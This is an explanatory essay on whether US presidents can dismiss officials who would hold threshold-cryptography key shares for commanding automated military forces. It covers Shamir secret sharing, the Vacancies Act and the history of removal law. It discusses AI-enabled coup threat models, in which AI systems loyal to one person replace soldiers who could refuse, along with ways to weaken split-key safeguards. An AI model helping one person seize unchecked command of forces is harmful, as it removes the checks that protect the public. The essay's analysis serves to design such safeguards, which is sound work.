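# Presidential removal power and the independence of appointed officials who hold military command keys

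## Command keys, keyholders and the power to dismiss them

The president of the United States appoints the senior officials of the executive branch and can dismiss most of them. The Constitution does not explicitly grant this removal power, and presidents, Congress and the courts have argued over its limits since 1789. Most of the argument has been about civilian officials, such as members of regulatory commissions, whom Congress wanted to give some independence from the president.

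Automation raises the same question in military command. Some proposals would split the authority to command automated forces, meaning weapons and military units that carry out orders without soldiers who could refuse them. Several officials, called keyholders, would each hold a key share, which is one piece of a cryptographic key. Authorizing a command would take several shares, so nobody, including the president, could do it alone. Somebody still has to choose the keyholders, and most of the obvious candidates in the US government are people the president appoints and can replace.

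### What is lost when soldiers cannot refuse

A president who wanted to use the army unlawfully, for example to stay in power after losing an election, would need many people to cooperate. Staff officers would have to write the orders, commanders would have to pass them down, and soldiers would have to carry them out. Any of these people can refuse, stall, ask for the order in writing or call a reporter. A president who expects refusals may never give the order, so the strength of this check is hard to measure from the historical record.

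*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need has spread power around. Once AI systems can do those people's work, the paper argues, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Its recommendations for governments include preventing any single person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers. A split command key is one way to put the first recommendation into practice.

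The argument is that automation weakens human refusal as a safeguard, not that it eliminates it. Automated units still need people to fuel and repair them, load their software and approve their targets, and those people can also refuse. But there are fewer of them, and most do their work long before anyone gives the critical order. Human refusal is also unreliable even without automation, since soldiers have carried out many coups.

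Another remedy would be to build the machines to reject unlawful orders. That could help a good deal, but a president who controls the people able to change the software could have them remove the restriction. Someone would still have to decide how many people must agree before the machines obey an order or before anyone changes their software.

### How far US forces are automated

It is hard for outsiders to tell how many American weapons can already act without an operator, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons its autonomy policy covers, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), some are capable of fully autonomous operation, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field.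 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he would gather the military's still-scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The governing policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has clearly defined that phrase, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) noted.

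For some weapons at least, a human is in the loop because a Pentagon directive requires it, and the executive branch can rewrite its own directives. It began to do so on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, ordered an update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision curtailed human judgment. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the deadline was 90 days and the stated aim was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update was therefore due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

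According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum also requires that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, which ends with the president, and that contracts prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. The contract requirement removes one outside party that could have stopped a misused system.

The Senate panel's proposed rules would write some of the human role into law. They would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes, and records of how a system selected its targets, but they would not require a second official to consent to the order itself.

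### How a threshold scheme works

The cryptography behind a split key is old and well understood. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they need one lock for every possible group of five, or 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

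Shamir replaced the padlocks with geometry, using the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. If the secret is the number 7, the person setting up the scheme draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step, so its height is 10 at step 1, 13 at step 2 and 16 at step 3. They give one of these three points to each of three officials and throw the drawing away. Any two officials can draw the line through their points and read off 7 where it crosses the axis. An official with only one point can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so the point alone reveals nothing about the secret.

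To make the secrecy exact, Shamir works with remainders after division by a prime number, so that the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Take the prime 17. The official whose point is (1, 10) can try every secret from 0 to 16 and will find exactly one slope that fits each of them. If the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power changes that. (A real key would use a vastly larger prime.)

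For a higher threshold the line becomes a curve. Three points fix a parabola, and in general *t* points fix a polynomial of degree *t* − 1:

$$q(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1} \pmod p$$

Here *s* is the secret, *p* is the prime, and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. Keyholder *i* receives *q*(*i*) as a share. In this threshold scheme, or *t*-of-*n* scheme, any *t* of the *n* shares recover the secret, and *t* − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

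Shamir's own example, a company that signs its cheques digitally, carries over to military orders with little change. Each executive has a card holding one share of the company's key. The signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. In the military version, a weapon checks the signature on each incoming order, as a bank would on a cheque, and ignores any order without a valid one. The signing device is a weak point, since a person who had tampered with it could keep the key. Later cryptographers found ways for keyholders to sign jointly without assembling the key in one place.

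Any *t* keyholders can issue an order, and any *n* − *t* + 1 can prevent one by withholding their shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it takes three keyholders to do either. In a 5-of-5 scheme, one keyholder can block every order, and Shamir warned that such a veto can paralyze a group. Paralysis does more harm in an armed force than in a company's accounts department. Keyholders could not sign every shot, so a workable scheme would probably have to apply to larger decisions, such as activating a force or sending it into a new area.

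Shamir recommended threshold schemes for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Using such a scheme does not make a group's members suspicious of one another. Three officials produce the same valid signature whether they each decide for themselves or all act on the same phone call from the White House.

### Why the nuclear two-person rule is a different thing

The film scene in which two officers turn two keys is a fair picture of the mechanism, since one key is useless without the other, but a poor guide to who decides. Readers who have seen it may think the United States already runs its most dangerous weapons this way. The two-key comparison is common in teaching, and UPF Cryptography's *Secret sharing*, a set of lecture notes, opens with it.

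The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the procedure. The president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity. A command centre turns his order into a short encrypted message containing authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If they match, the order is genuine and the crews proceed.

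For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share responsibility for a squadron of 50. The two officers in a crew turn their keys at the same moment to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. This is a 2-of-5 scheme, so four of the five crews would have to refuse to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle notes that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. This threshold prevents a single officer or crew from starting a war, and it also makes the president's order very hard to obstruct. The proposals for automated forces would instead apply the threshold to the decision to give the order.

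People in the nuclear chain of command can still slow or change a launch order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected launch order should ask the president for more information rather than refuse. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. This check depends on people who receive the order and find it strange, so it would be much weaker in automated forces unless somebody builds a substitute.

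The usual defence of sole authority is speed. With missiles in the air, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide, too little time to gather signatures. That defence is much weaker for an order to send automated units into an American city, because such an order could nearly always wait an hour for a second and third official to sign it.

No government is publicly known to have put its automated forces under split command keys. Without a track record, much of the case for or against such keys has to rest on the law governing the officials who would hold the key shares.

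### The legal terms

An official is removable at will if the president can dismiss them for any reason or none. An official has for-cause protection if a statute permits dismissal only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. An official with that protection can disagree with the president and keep the job, at least if the courts uphold the statute.

The Constitution distinguishes principal officers from inferior officers by how they are appointed. The president appoints principal officers, such as the secretary of defense, with the Senate's consent, and they answer only to the president. Inferior officers work under a superior officer's supervision, and Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint them.

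An independent agency is a federal body, usually a multi-member board, whose heads Congress protected from removal at will. The Federal Trade Commission is the standard example. Opponents of such protections usually rely on the unitary executive theory, which holds that all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. That theory gained much more legal support on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed these protections.

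Shamir described a variant of his scheme in which shares are unequal. The company's president gets three and can sign a cheque alone, while ordinary executives get one each and need each other. A command key system designed to restrain a US president would instead give each official one share, so that formally the president could not act without the others. But the president may be able to dismiss those officials and choose their replacements. Does a share count as separate if the president can dismiss the person who holds it?

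## How a president gains a key share by replacing its holder

A president who fires a keyholder gains a signature only if a replacement takes over the share and agrees to sign. Suppose the president, the defense secretary and a third official each hold one share in a 2-of-3 scheme, so the president needs one of the other two to sign with him. If both refuse and he fires one, he still needs a second signature, and only the remaining official could provide it until someone takes over the vacant share.

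Gaining a key share by replacing its holder takes four steps. First, the president dismisses the keyholder. Second, the keyholder loses access to the share. Third, someone takes over the vacant office, usually an acting official, who performs its duties temporarily without Senate confirmation to that office. Fourth, the new officeholder gets a working share, which may require a reissue (making a new share for the new holder and invalidating the old one). If the president can remove the official at will, he can usually complete the first three steps within days. The fourth depends on the key system's design.

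### Naming an acting official

A president can dismiss an official with very little formality. Defense Secretary James Mattis resigned in late 2018, effective at the end of February. On 23 December President Trump announced on Twitter that the deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan, would be acting secretary from 1 January. Miller-Gootnick (2019), in *Boundaries of the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, counts this as a firing, and Trump himself later said he had "essentially" fired Mattis. Trump replaced three cabinet secretaries with acting ones in that period and never stated his legal authority. A federal judge who examined an acting appointment in 2018 found no official order, only tweets. The people running a key system would have to decide whether a tweet is enough to cut off one keyholder and enrol another.

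The main statute on temporary replacements is the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act. It covers most executive branch offices that require Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) lists three groups who may fill in. By default, the "first assistant" to the office, normally the top deputy, takes over. The president may instead pick anyone the Senate has confirmed to a different post, or a senior employee of the same agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and earns at least the pay of a GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale.

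For most offices, that makes hundreds of people eligible. The president or his appointees chose many of them, and he needs only one who will sign. Courts have usually held that an acting official has all the powers of the office, so an acting keyholder could probably do whatever the confirmed one could, unless the law creating the key system provided otherwise. In Stanford Law School's *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?*, a September 2026 podcast, the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell recalled Trump saying in his first term that he loved his "actings" because they gave him more flexibility.

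The Act also limits acting service to 210 days from the start of the vacancy, or about 300 days if the vacancy exists when a new president takes office or arises within 60 days afterwards. Naming a second acting official does not restart the clock. But acting service can continue while a first or second nomination is before the Senate, and for another 210 days after each of those nominations fails. The nominee usually cannot be the acting official. Congress wrote these limits to stop presidents from bypassing the Senate for months or years, so they provide almost no protection against an acting keyholder who only has to sign once.

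Enforcement is slow as well. If someone fills in unlawfully, their acts covered by the statute have no legal force, and no later official can ratify them. But the Act contains no express procedure for removing the unlawful official, so usually someone injured by the action has to sue. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also reports overstays. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, dated 17 September 2026, reported that the Education Department's acting inspector general had served unlawfully from 7 December 2025 to 7 April 2026, a violation that had ended five months earlier. A court can declare an order to automated units void, but the weapons check only the signature and will have carried out the order before the court rules.

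Even the rule that unlawful acts are void may cover very little. Several federal appeals courts apply it only to duties that the absent officer could not have delegated. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of those courts conceded that this makes the Act's scope "vanishingly small". Under that reading, a court might uphold the signature of an acting official who was serving unlawfully, unless the law creating the key system allowed only the holder of that office to use the share.

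Leaving the office empty can also help the president. If nobody is lawfully filling in for a subordinate official, the agency head may perform the duties reserved to that official. If Congress made a Pentagon official a keyholder and the president fired that official, the defense secretary could claim the right to use the vacant share as well as his own. Congress can prevent this by expressly barring the agency head from performing the duties of the office.

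The Act does not cover every likely keyholder. It probably leaves out uniformed officers, and a separate statute makes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff fill in for the chairman. It also excludes members of the multimember boards that govern independent establishments, so a president cannot use it to put an acting member on such a board. Presidents have sometimes claimed an inherent power to do so. By April 2026 the courts that had considered the merits of that claim had rejected it, though appeals were continuing. In cases about two small foreign-aid foundations, trial judges held that the acts of such appointees were void. A keyholder who sits on a board is therefore harder to replace quickly than one who runs an office alone, because the president would have to get a successor confirmed by the Senate or wait for a recess to appoint one.

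### Does the Vacancies Act apply after a firing?

Under the U.S. Code, an acting official can take over a job once the previous holder has died, resigned or become "otherwise unable to perform" it. The text does not mention firing, and lawyers disagree about whether a fired official counts as "otherwise unable". A president who dismissed a keyholder for refusing to sign could use this law to install an acting replacement only if a fired official does count.

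Miller-Gootnick argues that the Act does not cover firings. The Act lists death and resignation, followed by a general phrase about inability to serve, and courts often read such a phrase as covering only things of the same kind as those listed. Firing differs from death and resignation because the president chooses it. The phrase would still cover strokes, imprisonment and the like. Congress also provided that the end of a fixed term counts as an inability to serve, which would be unnecessary if every vacancy already counted. On this reading, a president cannot fire a Senate-approved official and then install someone the Senate did not approve for that job.

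The opposing argument is that a person who has lost the job is unable to perform its duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the phrase is broad, and the Act contains no exception for firings. O'Connell has found that the text, the legislative history and policy all favour applying the Act to firings. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took the same position on 14 November 2018. Two weeks later a federal judge said that the Act does not apply to firings, in a remark that was not necessary to the decision.

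Miller-Gootnick concedes that the narrower reading is weakest on policy, because it would leave a president unable to fill most offices temporarily after a firing, even in an emergency. He proposes that Congress let only the first assistant step in for a fired official. This would improve the protection of a command key, because the president could no longer search the whole government for someone willing to sign. The president could still appoint a loyal deputy and then fire the keyholder.

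The narrower reading probably would not protect a keyholder in practice. A president can press an official to resign, and the Vacancies Act plainly covers resignations. When Veterans Affairs Secretary David Shulkin left in 2018, he said he had been fired and the White House said he had quit. The Defense Department has its own statute, under which the deputy secretary takes over, but Congress amended it in 2014 to use the same words as the Vacancies Act, so the same dispute arises there. The acting official would be at work while the courts decided who was right, and might already have the share.

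According to Driesen (2021), in *Making Appointment the Means of Presidential Removal of Officers*, Andrew Jackson, Andrew Johnson, Richard Nixon and Trump all replaced Senate-approved officials with people they had chosen alone, to weaken legal constraints on the presidency.

A president may be able to force out an official whom only someone else can dismiss, by replacing the person who holds that power. The D.C. Circuit (2025) read the statute to mean that only the Librarian of Congress can remove the Register of Copyrights. In May 2025 Trump fired the Librarian. He then named an acting Librarian and directed that person to remove the Register, according to the government's application in *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Register sued. Giving another official the sole power to dismiss a keyholder therefore adds little protection if the president can replace that other official.

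### Person, office or device

An acting official with full legal authority may still lack a key share, depending on whether the share belongs to a person, an office or a device.

Engineers can tie a share to a person by encrypting it so that only the keyholder can unlock it, for example with a memorized passphrase. A replacement would then take office without the share. But the dismissed official, now a private citizen, would still have a share that works in combination with others, which is a problem if the president had a good reason for the firing. An official who had been selling secrets would remain part of the command system until someone revoked his share. The law could also require a departing official to give up the passphrase, and encryption would not protect the share if the official complied.

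If the share belongs to an office, a central server might hold it and give access to whoever the personnel records list as, say, attorney general. This is convenient, and access to ordinary office software often works the same way. But the share then passes to the acting official as soon as someone updates the records, without being reissued, so the president gets it simply by making the appointment.

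A share can also be stored on a device, such as a card or a sealed module, that works for anyone who has it. The device would probably be kept in a safe inside a government building, and a dismissed official would lose access to the building before being able to remove it. A president could then collect shares by firing one keyholder after another and keeping their devices, without needing to appoint replacements. Locking each device with a passphrase would prevent this, and it would also tie the share to a person again.

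None of these arrangements is satisfactory alone. The president gains too much power if a share passes automatically to its holder's successor, but if it never passes, former officials keep command authority and new ones lack it. The usual solution in cryptography is to reissue shares, but that requires deciding who must agree to the reissue.

### Reissuing a share

Keyholders can replace all their shares without changing the secret and without anyone assembling it. The earlier line, 7 + 3*x*, has the secret 7. If each share is now the remainder after dividing by 11, the three officials' shares are 10, 2 and 5.

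Now the president fires the third official, and the other two want to make the old share useless. They add a second line that starts at zero, such as 4*x*:

$$(7 + 3x) + 4x = 7 + 7x \pmod{11}$$

The new line still crosses the vertical axis at 7, so the secret is the same and the weapons need no change. But every share is different from before.

| Position | Old share | Amount added | New share (mod 11) |
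|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose the fired official kept the 5 and persuades the first official, whose new share is 3, to help give an order. The line through height 3 at step 1 and height 5 at step 3 is 2 + *x*, so they recover 2 instead of 7, and the weapons reject their signature.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a way to renew the shares without trusting any one person to choose the added line. Each holder picks a random line through zero (or a random curve, for higher thresholds), sends every other holder the line's height at that holder's position, and adds up the heights received. If the first official picks 6*x* and the second picks 9*x*, the total is 15*x*, which becomes 4*x* because only the remainder after division by 11 is kept. To exclude a holder, the others send that holder none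 of these numbers, which leaves the holder with an obsolete share.

Share refreshing was designed for secrets held by computer servers, to stop an intruder who breaks into the servers one at a time. If a secret has to last five years, the intruder has five years to collect enough shares. With weekly refreshing, he has to collect enough within a single week. A president who fires keyholders one by one and keeps their devices is in much the same position as this intruder, and refreshing the shares after each firing would stop him too.

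The replacement still needs the new third share, 6. The other two officials could send him their shares so he could calculate it, but then he would know two points on the line and therefore the secret. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, they disguise their shares first. They jointly generate a random line that is zero at step 3, such as 2*x* − 6, and add its values to their shares. The first official's 3 becomes 10 and the second official's 10 becomes 8. The replacement draws the line through these two points, which falls by 2 at each step, and reads off 6 at step 3. This is the right share because the random line is zero there. His line crosses the axis at 1, from which he can learn nothing about the secret, 7.

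A government may also want to change the number of keyholders or the threshold. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) shows how to pass a secret to an entirely different group. Each participating old holder treats his own share as a secret, splits it and sends one piece to every new holder. The new holders combine the pieces they receive into new shares, again without anyone assembling the key. Any set of old holders large enough to use the key can do this, even if the others object.

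If *t* keyholders side with the president even once, they could move the key to a new scheme in which he needs nobody else. Unlike a single successful order, which might be reversible, this transfer could not be undone unless someone could still change the key that the weapons accept.

Old shares are also a problem. A single old share is useless among new ones, but two old shares from the example, 10 and 5, still give 7. Desmedt and Jajodia's method therefore requires at least *n* − *t* + 1 old holders in a *t*-of-*n* scheme to erase their shares, so that fewer than *t* survive. In a 5-of-7 scheme, that is three people. It is hard to prove that a former official has not kept a copy. The surest remedy is to give the weapons a new key, but anyone who can do that has more power than any keyholder.

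### Who has to agree to the reissue

In the example, the first official could not have produced the newcomer's share alone, because one point does not determine a line. In general, fewer than *t* shares give no information about any other share. So if there is no central issuer, at least *t* holders must cooperate to issue a replacement share. Even if the president fires a keyholder and names an acting successor, and the courts uphold both actions, the successor will have no share to sign with until those holders help.

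This is a stronger check than it may look, because reissuing a share takes as many cooperating keyholders as the order itself. A president who already has *t* people willing to sign has no need to replace anyone, and if he has fewer, they cannot force a reissue. He can still hope that some keyholders who would refuse the order will agree to the reissue, because it looks routine or because they think the law requires it. They would probably recognize his purpose if he fired someone in the middle of a crisis, but they might not if he had quietly replaced the person six months earlier.

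The keyholders also have to decide for themselves whether to give a replacement a share. The servers in Herzberg and colleagues' design run the protocol automatically and rely on "system management" to install the right programs and public keys for communicating with each other. That is sensible for servers, but in a command system it would let whoever maintains the list of keyholders decide who counts as the third official. The other officials' machines would then supply the new share without those officials' approval.

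Requiring consent has drawbacks serious enough that a government might reject it. Cabinet members leave often, and nearly all of them leave when a new president takes office. Each time, the remaining keyholders would have to approve their successors' shares. Outgoing officials could refuse and leave a newly elected president without a working command system, which is roughly the kind of abuse the split key was supposed to prevent. Vacancies can also destroy the key. Once three of the seven shares in a 5-of-7 scheme are gone, the four remaining holders can neither give an order nor make new shares.

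Military planners will not want to risk that, and the obvious precaution is a backup. A central issuer keeps the original line, or the complete key, and issues shares whenever the government needs them. The issuer can read off the 6 for the new third official, but can also read off the 7, and so could sign any order alone. With a central issuer, a president who lawfully dismisses an official can get the share to the replacement, provided that the issuer follows the president's instructions about who holds which office.

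An administrator who can change the weapons' root key, the number each weapon uses to check signatures, is just as powerful. That administrator can create a new secret and either split it among more agreeable people or leave it whole. The original keyholders would still have their shares, but those shares could no longer be used to command the weapons.

Either way, the issuer or administrator is the holder who matters, even if no organization chart lists that person as a keyholder. This person is probably an employee or contractor under the defense secretary, whom the president can dismiss. It makes sense to ask about this person before counting the shares in a proposal for a split command key.

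### Counting the president's shares

Let *p* be the number of shares that the president holds himself. Let *r* be the number of other shares that he can put into the hands of compliant people. Some of their holders may be willing already, and he may have to replace others. He can command alone when

$$p + r \ge t$$

A seat counts toward *r* only if the president can replace its holder, find someone who will sign, and get that person a working share. A seat that fails any of these conditions can count later if he finds a way around the obstacle.

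Take a 5-of-7 scheme with these keyholders:

| Keyholder | Can the president replace the holder? |
|---|---|
| President | Holds this share himself |
| Defense secretary | Yes; the deputy secretary normally fills in |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes; the vice chairman normally fills in |
| Attorney general | Yes; the deputy fills in unless he picks someone else |
| Director of an authorization board | Depends on the law that creates the job |
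| Speaker of the House | No; the House elects the speaker |
| Senior federal judge | No; only Congress can remove a judge, by impeachment |

(The board is hypothetical, and it is a separate question whether the Constitution would let a member of Congress or a judge hold a command key at all.)

If a statute protects the director from removal at will and the courts uphold it, the president controls four shares, one short of the threshold. He holds one himself (*p* = 1) and can fill the seats that hold three others (*r* = 3). He still needs the director, the speaker or the judge to agree, and each of them can refuse without losing the job.

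Now suppose he can remove the director, and a central issuer gives the replacement a working share. Then *r* = 4, and 1 + 4 = 5 meets the threshold. Once he has made enough appointments, he can give the order alone, even though seven people formally hold shares. The speaker and the judge still hold valid shares, but they cannot block the order, because blocking a 5-of-7 scheme takes three people.

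That result assumes he finds a compliant person for every seat. He needs all five signatures, so one appointee who unexpectedly refuses will delay him until he replaces that person too.

This scenario also assumes that a central issuer creates the shares. Without one, firing the director leaves six keyholders, and five of them must cooperate to make the new director's share. The president's side has at most four, so even if he can fire the director at will, he needs the consent of the speaker or the judge, one of whom might treat the reissue as a formality. He also has a strong reason to keep the defense secretary, the chairman and the attorney general in place, since he could not replace their shares without outside help either.

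With a central issuer, the director's legal protection matters in this group only at a threshold of five. At four, the president can command alone even if he cannot fire the director, while at six he has too few shares even if he can fire the director at will. A threshold of six would therefore remove the need to rely on the director's protection, but any two keyholders could then block an order. The speaker and the judge could together stop every use of automated forces, including a defense against an attack, and the same would happen if any two officials were ill or out of reach. Orders are harder to block at a threshold of five, but that threshold restrains the president only if Congress can validly stop him from firing the director.

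## The legal dispute over removal, from 1789 to 2024

Whether Congress can stop a president from firing an official is one of the oldest disputes in American constitutional law. The Constitution provides for impeachment, in which the House accuses an official and the Senate can remove him by a two-thirds vote, but for no other way to dismiss anyone in the executive branch. The delegates who drafted it in 1787 did not discuss the subject. Nearly everyone agrees there must be an easier way than impeachment, so lawyers have had to infer from clauses about other things who may dismiss an official and on what grounds.

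### Two readings of the Constitution

Supporters of presidential control start from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in the president and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". They argue that he cannot enforce every law himself and cannot answer for the work of subordinates he cannot remove. Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash made the textual case in 1994. Bamzai and Prakash (2023), in *The Executive Power of Removal*, add the historical argument that in the founding era "executive power" already included the authority to dismiss executive officials at pleasure. Early presidents acted on that understanding, issuing commissions that lasted only during the president's pleasure.

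Another argument for removal power rests on democracy, and it is probably the most awkward one for anybody proposing protected keyholders. Voters choose the president but not the officials under him, so they can hold him responsible for what those officials do only if he can fire them. Otherwise he can truthfully say that a bad decision was not his, and voters cannot remove the official who made it, such as a keyholder who wrongly blocked the defense of a city.

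Supporters of congressional power start from Article I, which lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers. Congress creates the offices below the president and sets their duties, pay and terms, so they argue that it may also decide when an officeholder can be removed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Myers v. US* (1926), reasoned that since Congress can create and abolish an office, it can determine who may remove its holder. Justice James McReynolds, another dissenter, compared removal to a hanging, an executive act for which the legislature decides the time, place and method.

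Both readings are incomplete. The presidential side has to show that Article II includes the power to remove officials and also that Congress cannot limit that power, a further claim scholars call indefeasibility. The congressional side has to say where Congress's power stops, since the same reasoning seems to let Congress protect a secretary of state whom the president no longer trusts. The text alone won't settle the dispute. Wurman (2020) finds four plausible readings of just the clause vesting the executive power, with different implications for removal.

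### What the First Congress decided in 1789

Within months of first meeting, Congress had to consider who could remove executive officers, when it created a Department of Foreign Affairs. Lawyers call the outcome the Decision of 1789. *New Light on the Decision of 1789* (Prakash, 2006) sorts the views in the House into four theories. Some members thought the Constitution itself gave the president the power to remove officers. Others thought Congress could choose whether to give it to him. A third group thought the Senate had to consent to removals because it consented to appointments, and a handful thought impeachment was the only way to remove an officer. Alexander Hamilton had taken the Senate-consent view in *The Federalist* a year earlier, but later changed his mind in the president's favour.

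The original bill described the secretary as "to be removable from office by the President". The House first voted to keep those words. On 22 June Egbert Benson of New York, an ally of James Madison, proposed replacing them with a clause about paperwork: the chief clerk would take charge of the department's records whenever the president removed the secretary. Benson's reason was that the old words looked like a grant of power from Congress, while the new clause assumed that the president already had the power. The U.S. Supreme Court later set out the votes in *Myers*:

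| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House: strike "to be removable by the President" (first attempt) | 20 | 34 |
| House: add Benson's clause about the records | 30 | 18 |
| House: strike "to be removable by the President" (Benson's motion) | 31 | 19 |
| House: pass the bill | 29 | 22 |
| Senate: strike the clause recognizing the president's power | 10 | 10, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie against |

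But different members made up the majorities. Only about half of the 31 members who voted to strike the old words later voted for the bill; the rest opposed it. About half of the bill's supporters had voted to keep the old words. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin inferred that those supporters thought the removal power was Congress's to give. If he was right, fewer than a third of the House believed that the Constitution gave it to the president.

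Prakash replies that the bill's supporters disagreed about tactics, not principle. Congress passed three acts that year with nearly the same clause, for Foreign Affairs, War and the Treasury. A member who thought the president needed Congress's permission to remove officers had no good reason to vote three times for a clause that didn't give permission and assumed he needed none. Afterwards, members and newspapers repeatedly described the acts as endorsing Madison's theory.

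In *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), Shugerman counted what members said as well as how they voted, and found that only nine of the 53 participating House members explicitly endorsed a constitutional removal power. Some of those nine wavered. According to Shugerman, Madison lacked the votes for his theory, so he retreated to wording that each faction could interpret its own way. The First Congress did not add a clause explaining what it meant, though it often did so in other legislation.

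The figure of nine is less striking than it looks, because by the count in *Myers* only 14 of the bill's 29 House supporters spoke in the debate, and nine may be most of those. But Shugerman has the stronger argument on indefeasibility. The three departmental acts put no limits on the grounds for removal, so a majority could pass them without deciding whether such limits would be valid. Madison did say that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the executive power, but he also thought that a different rule might suit the comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial.

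Even so, 1789 gives little comfort to a military keyholder. Shugerman accepts that a House majority wanted the president alone to be able to dismiss the heads of all three departments, including War. The disagreement within that majority was over whether Congress could have chosen otherwise. (In 2026 the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) treated the matter as settled in 1789, and the dissenters thought the record much too mixed for that.)

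### A debt commission and a bank

Congress soon gave some power to people the president could not fire. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790 bought back government debt left over from the Revolutionary War. Its five members were the chief justice, the vice president, the attorney general and the heads of the State and Treasury departments. *The Removal Question*, a timeline by Bamzai and Shane, scholars on opposite sides of the dispute, cites the legal scholar Christine Chabot's view that such a body supports an originalist argument for independent agencies. On this view, the founding generation can't have thought that the president had to be able to fire everyone who helped carry out the law, because it gave the chief justice a vote on spending federal money.

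The Supreme Court answered in a 2021 footnote that the other three of the five members belonged to the cabinet and served at the president's will. In split-key terms, the president could replace enough members to get his way by majority vote, while the chief justice and the vice president could object but not block him. Chabot's example is decent evidence that Congress could seat independent officials beside removable ones, but weaker evidence that Congress could let the independent ones prevail.

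Andrew Jackson's fight with the Second Bank of the United States came closer to the firing of a keyholder. The Bank's charter gave the treasury secretary, not the president, the decision to move federal deposits elsewhere. In 1833 Jackson wanted them moved to weaken the Bank. Secretary William Duane refused because he read the law as allowing the move only if he judged the deposits unsafe. Jackson fired him and installed Roger Taney, who gave the order a few days later. The Senate censured Jackson, but his allies expunged the censure near the end of his second term.

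### *Myers* and the Portland postmaster

After the Civil War, Congress tried to give the Senate a say in dismissals, most famously in the Tenure of Office Act of 1867. An 1876 law extended this to postmasters and led to the Supreme Court's first full ruling on removal.

Frank Myers became postmaster of Portland, Oregon, in July 1917, for a term of four years. The Wilson administration demanded his resignation in January 1920, and when he refused, the postmaster general removed him on the president's orders. The law required the Senate's consent, but the administration did not seek it. Myers sued for $8,838.71 in lost salary and died before the case ended. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled against his estate and held that the consent requirement was unconstitutional.

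Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, wrote the opinion. He relied heavily on the precedent of 1789, but he also gave a practical reason for treating removals differently from appointments. When the Senate rejects a nominee, the president can usually find another good one. When the Senate blocks a dismissal, he must keep a particular person whose faults he knows better than the senators do. Taft called each department head the president's "alter ego" in matters where the president must exercise his own authority. He wrote that a president who loses confidence in a department head must be able to remove him "without delay".

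Taft did allow that Congress could assign some decisions to a particular officer, and that the president might then be unable to overrule that officer in a given case. But the president could fire the officer afterwards for using that discretion badly. A statute on command keys could make the decision to sign or refuse the keyholder's alone, and forbid the president to sign in the keyholder's place. Under *Myers*, the president could still dismiss the keyholder for refusing and ask a successor to sign.

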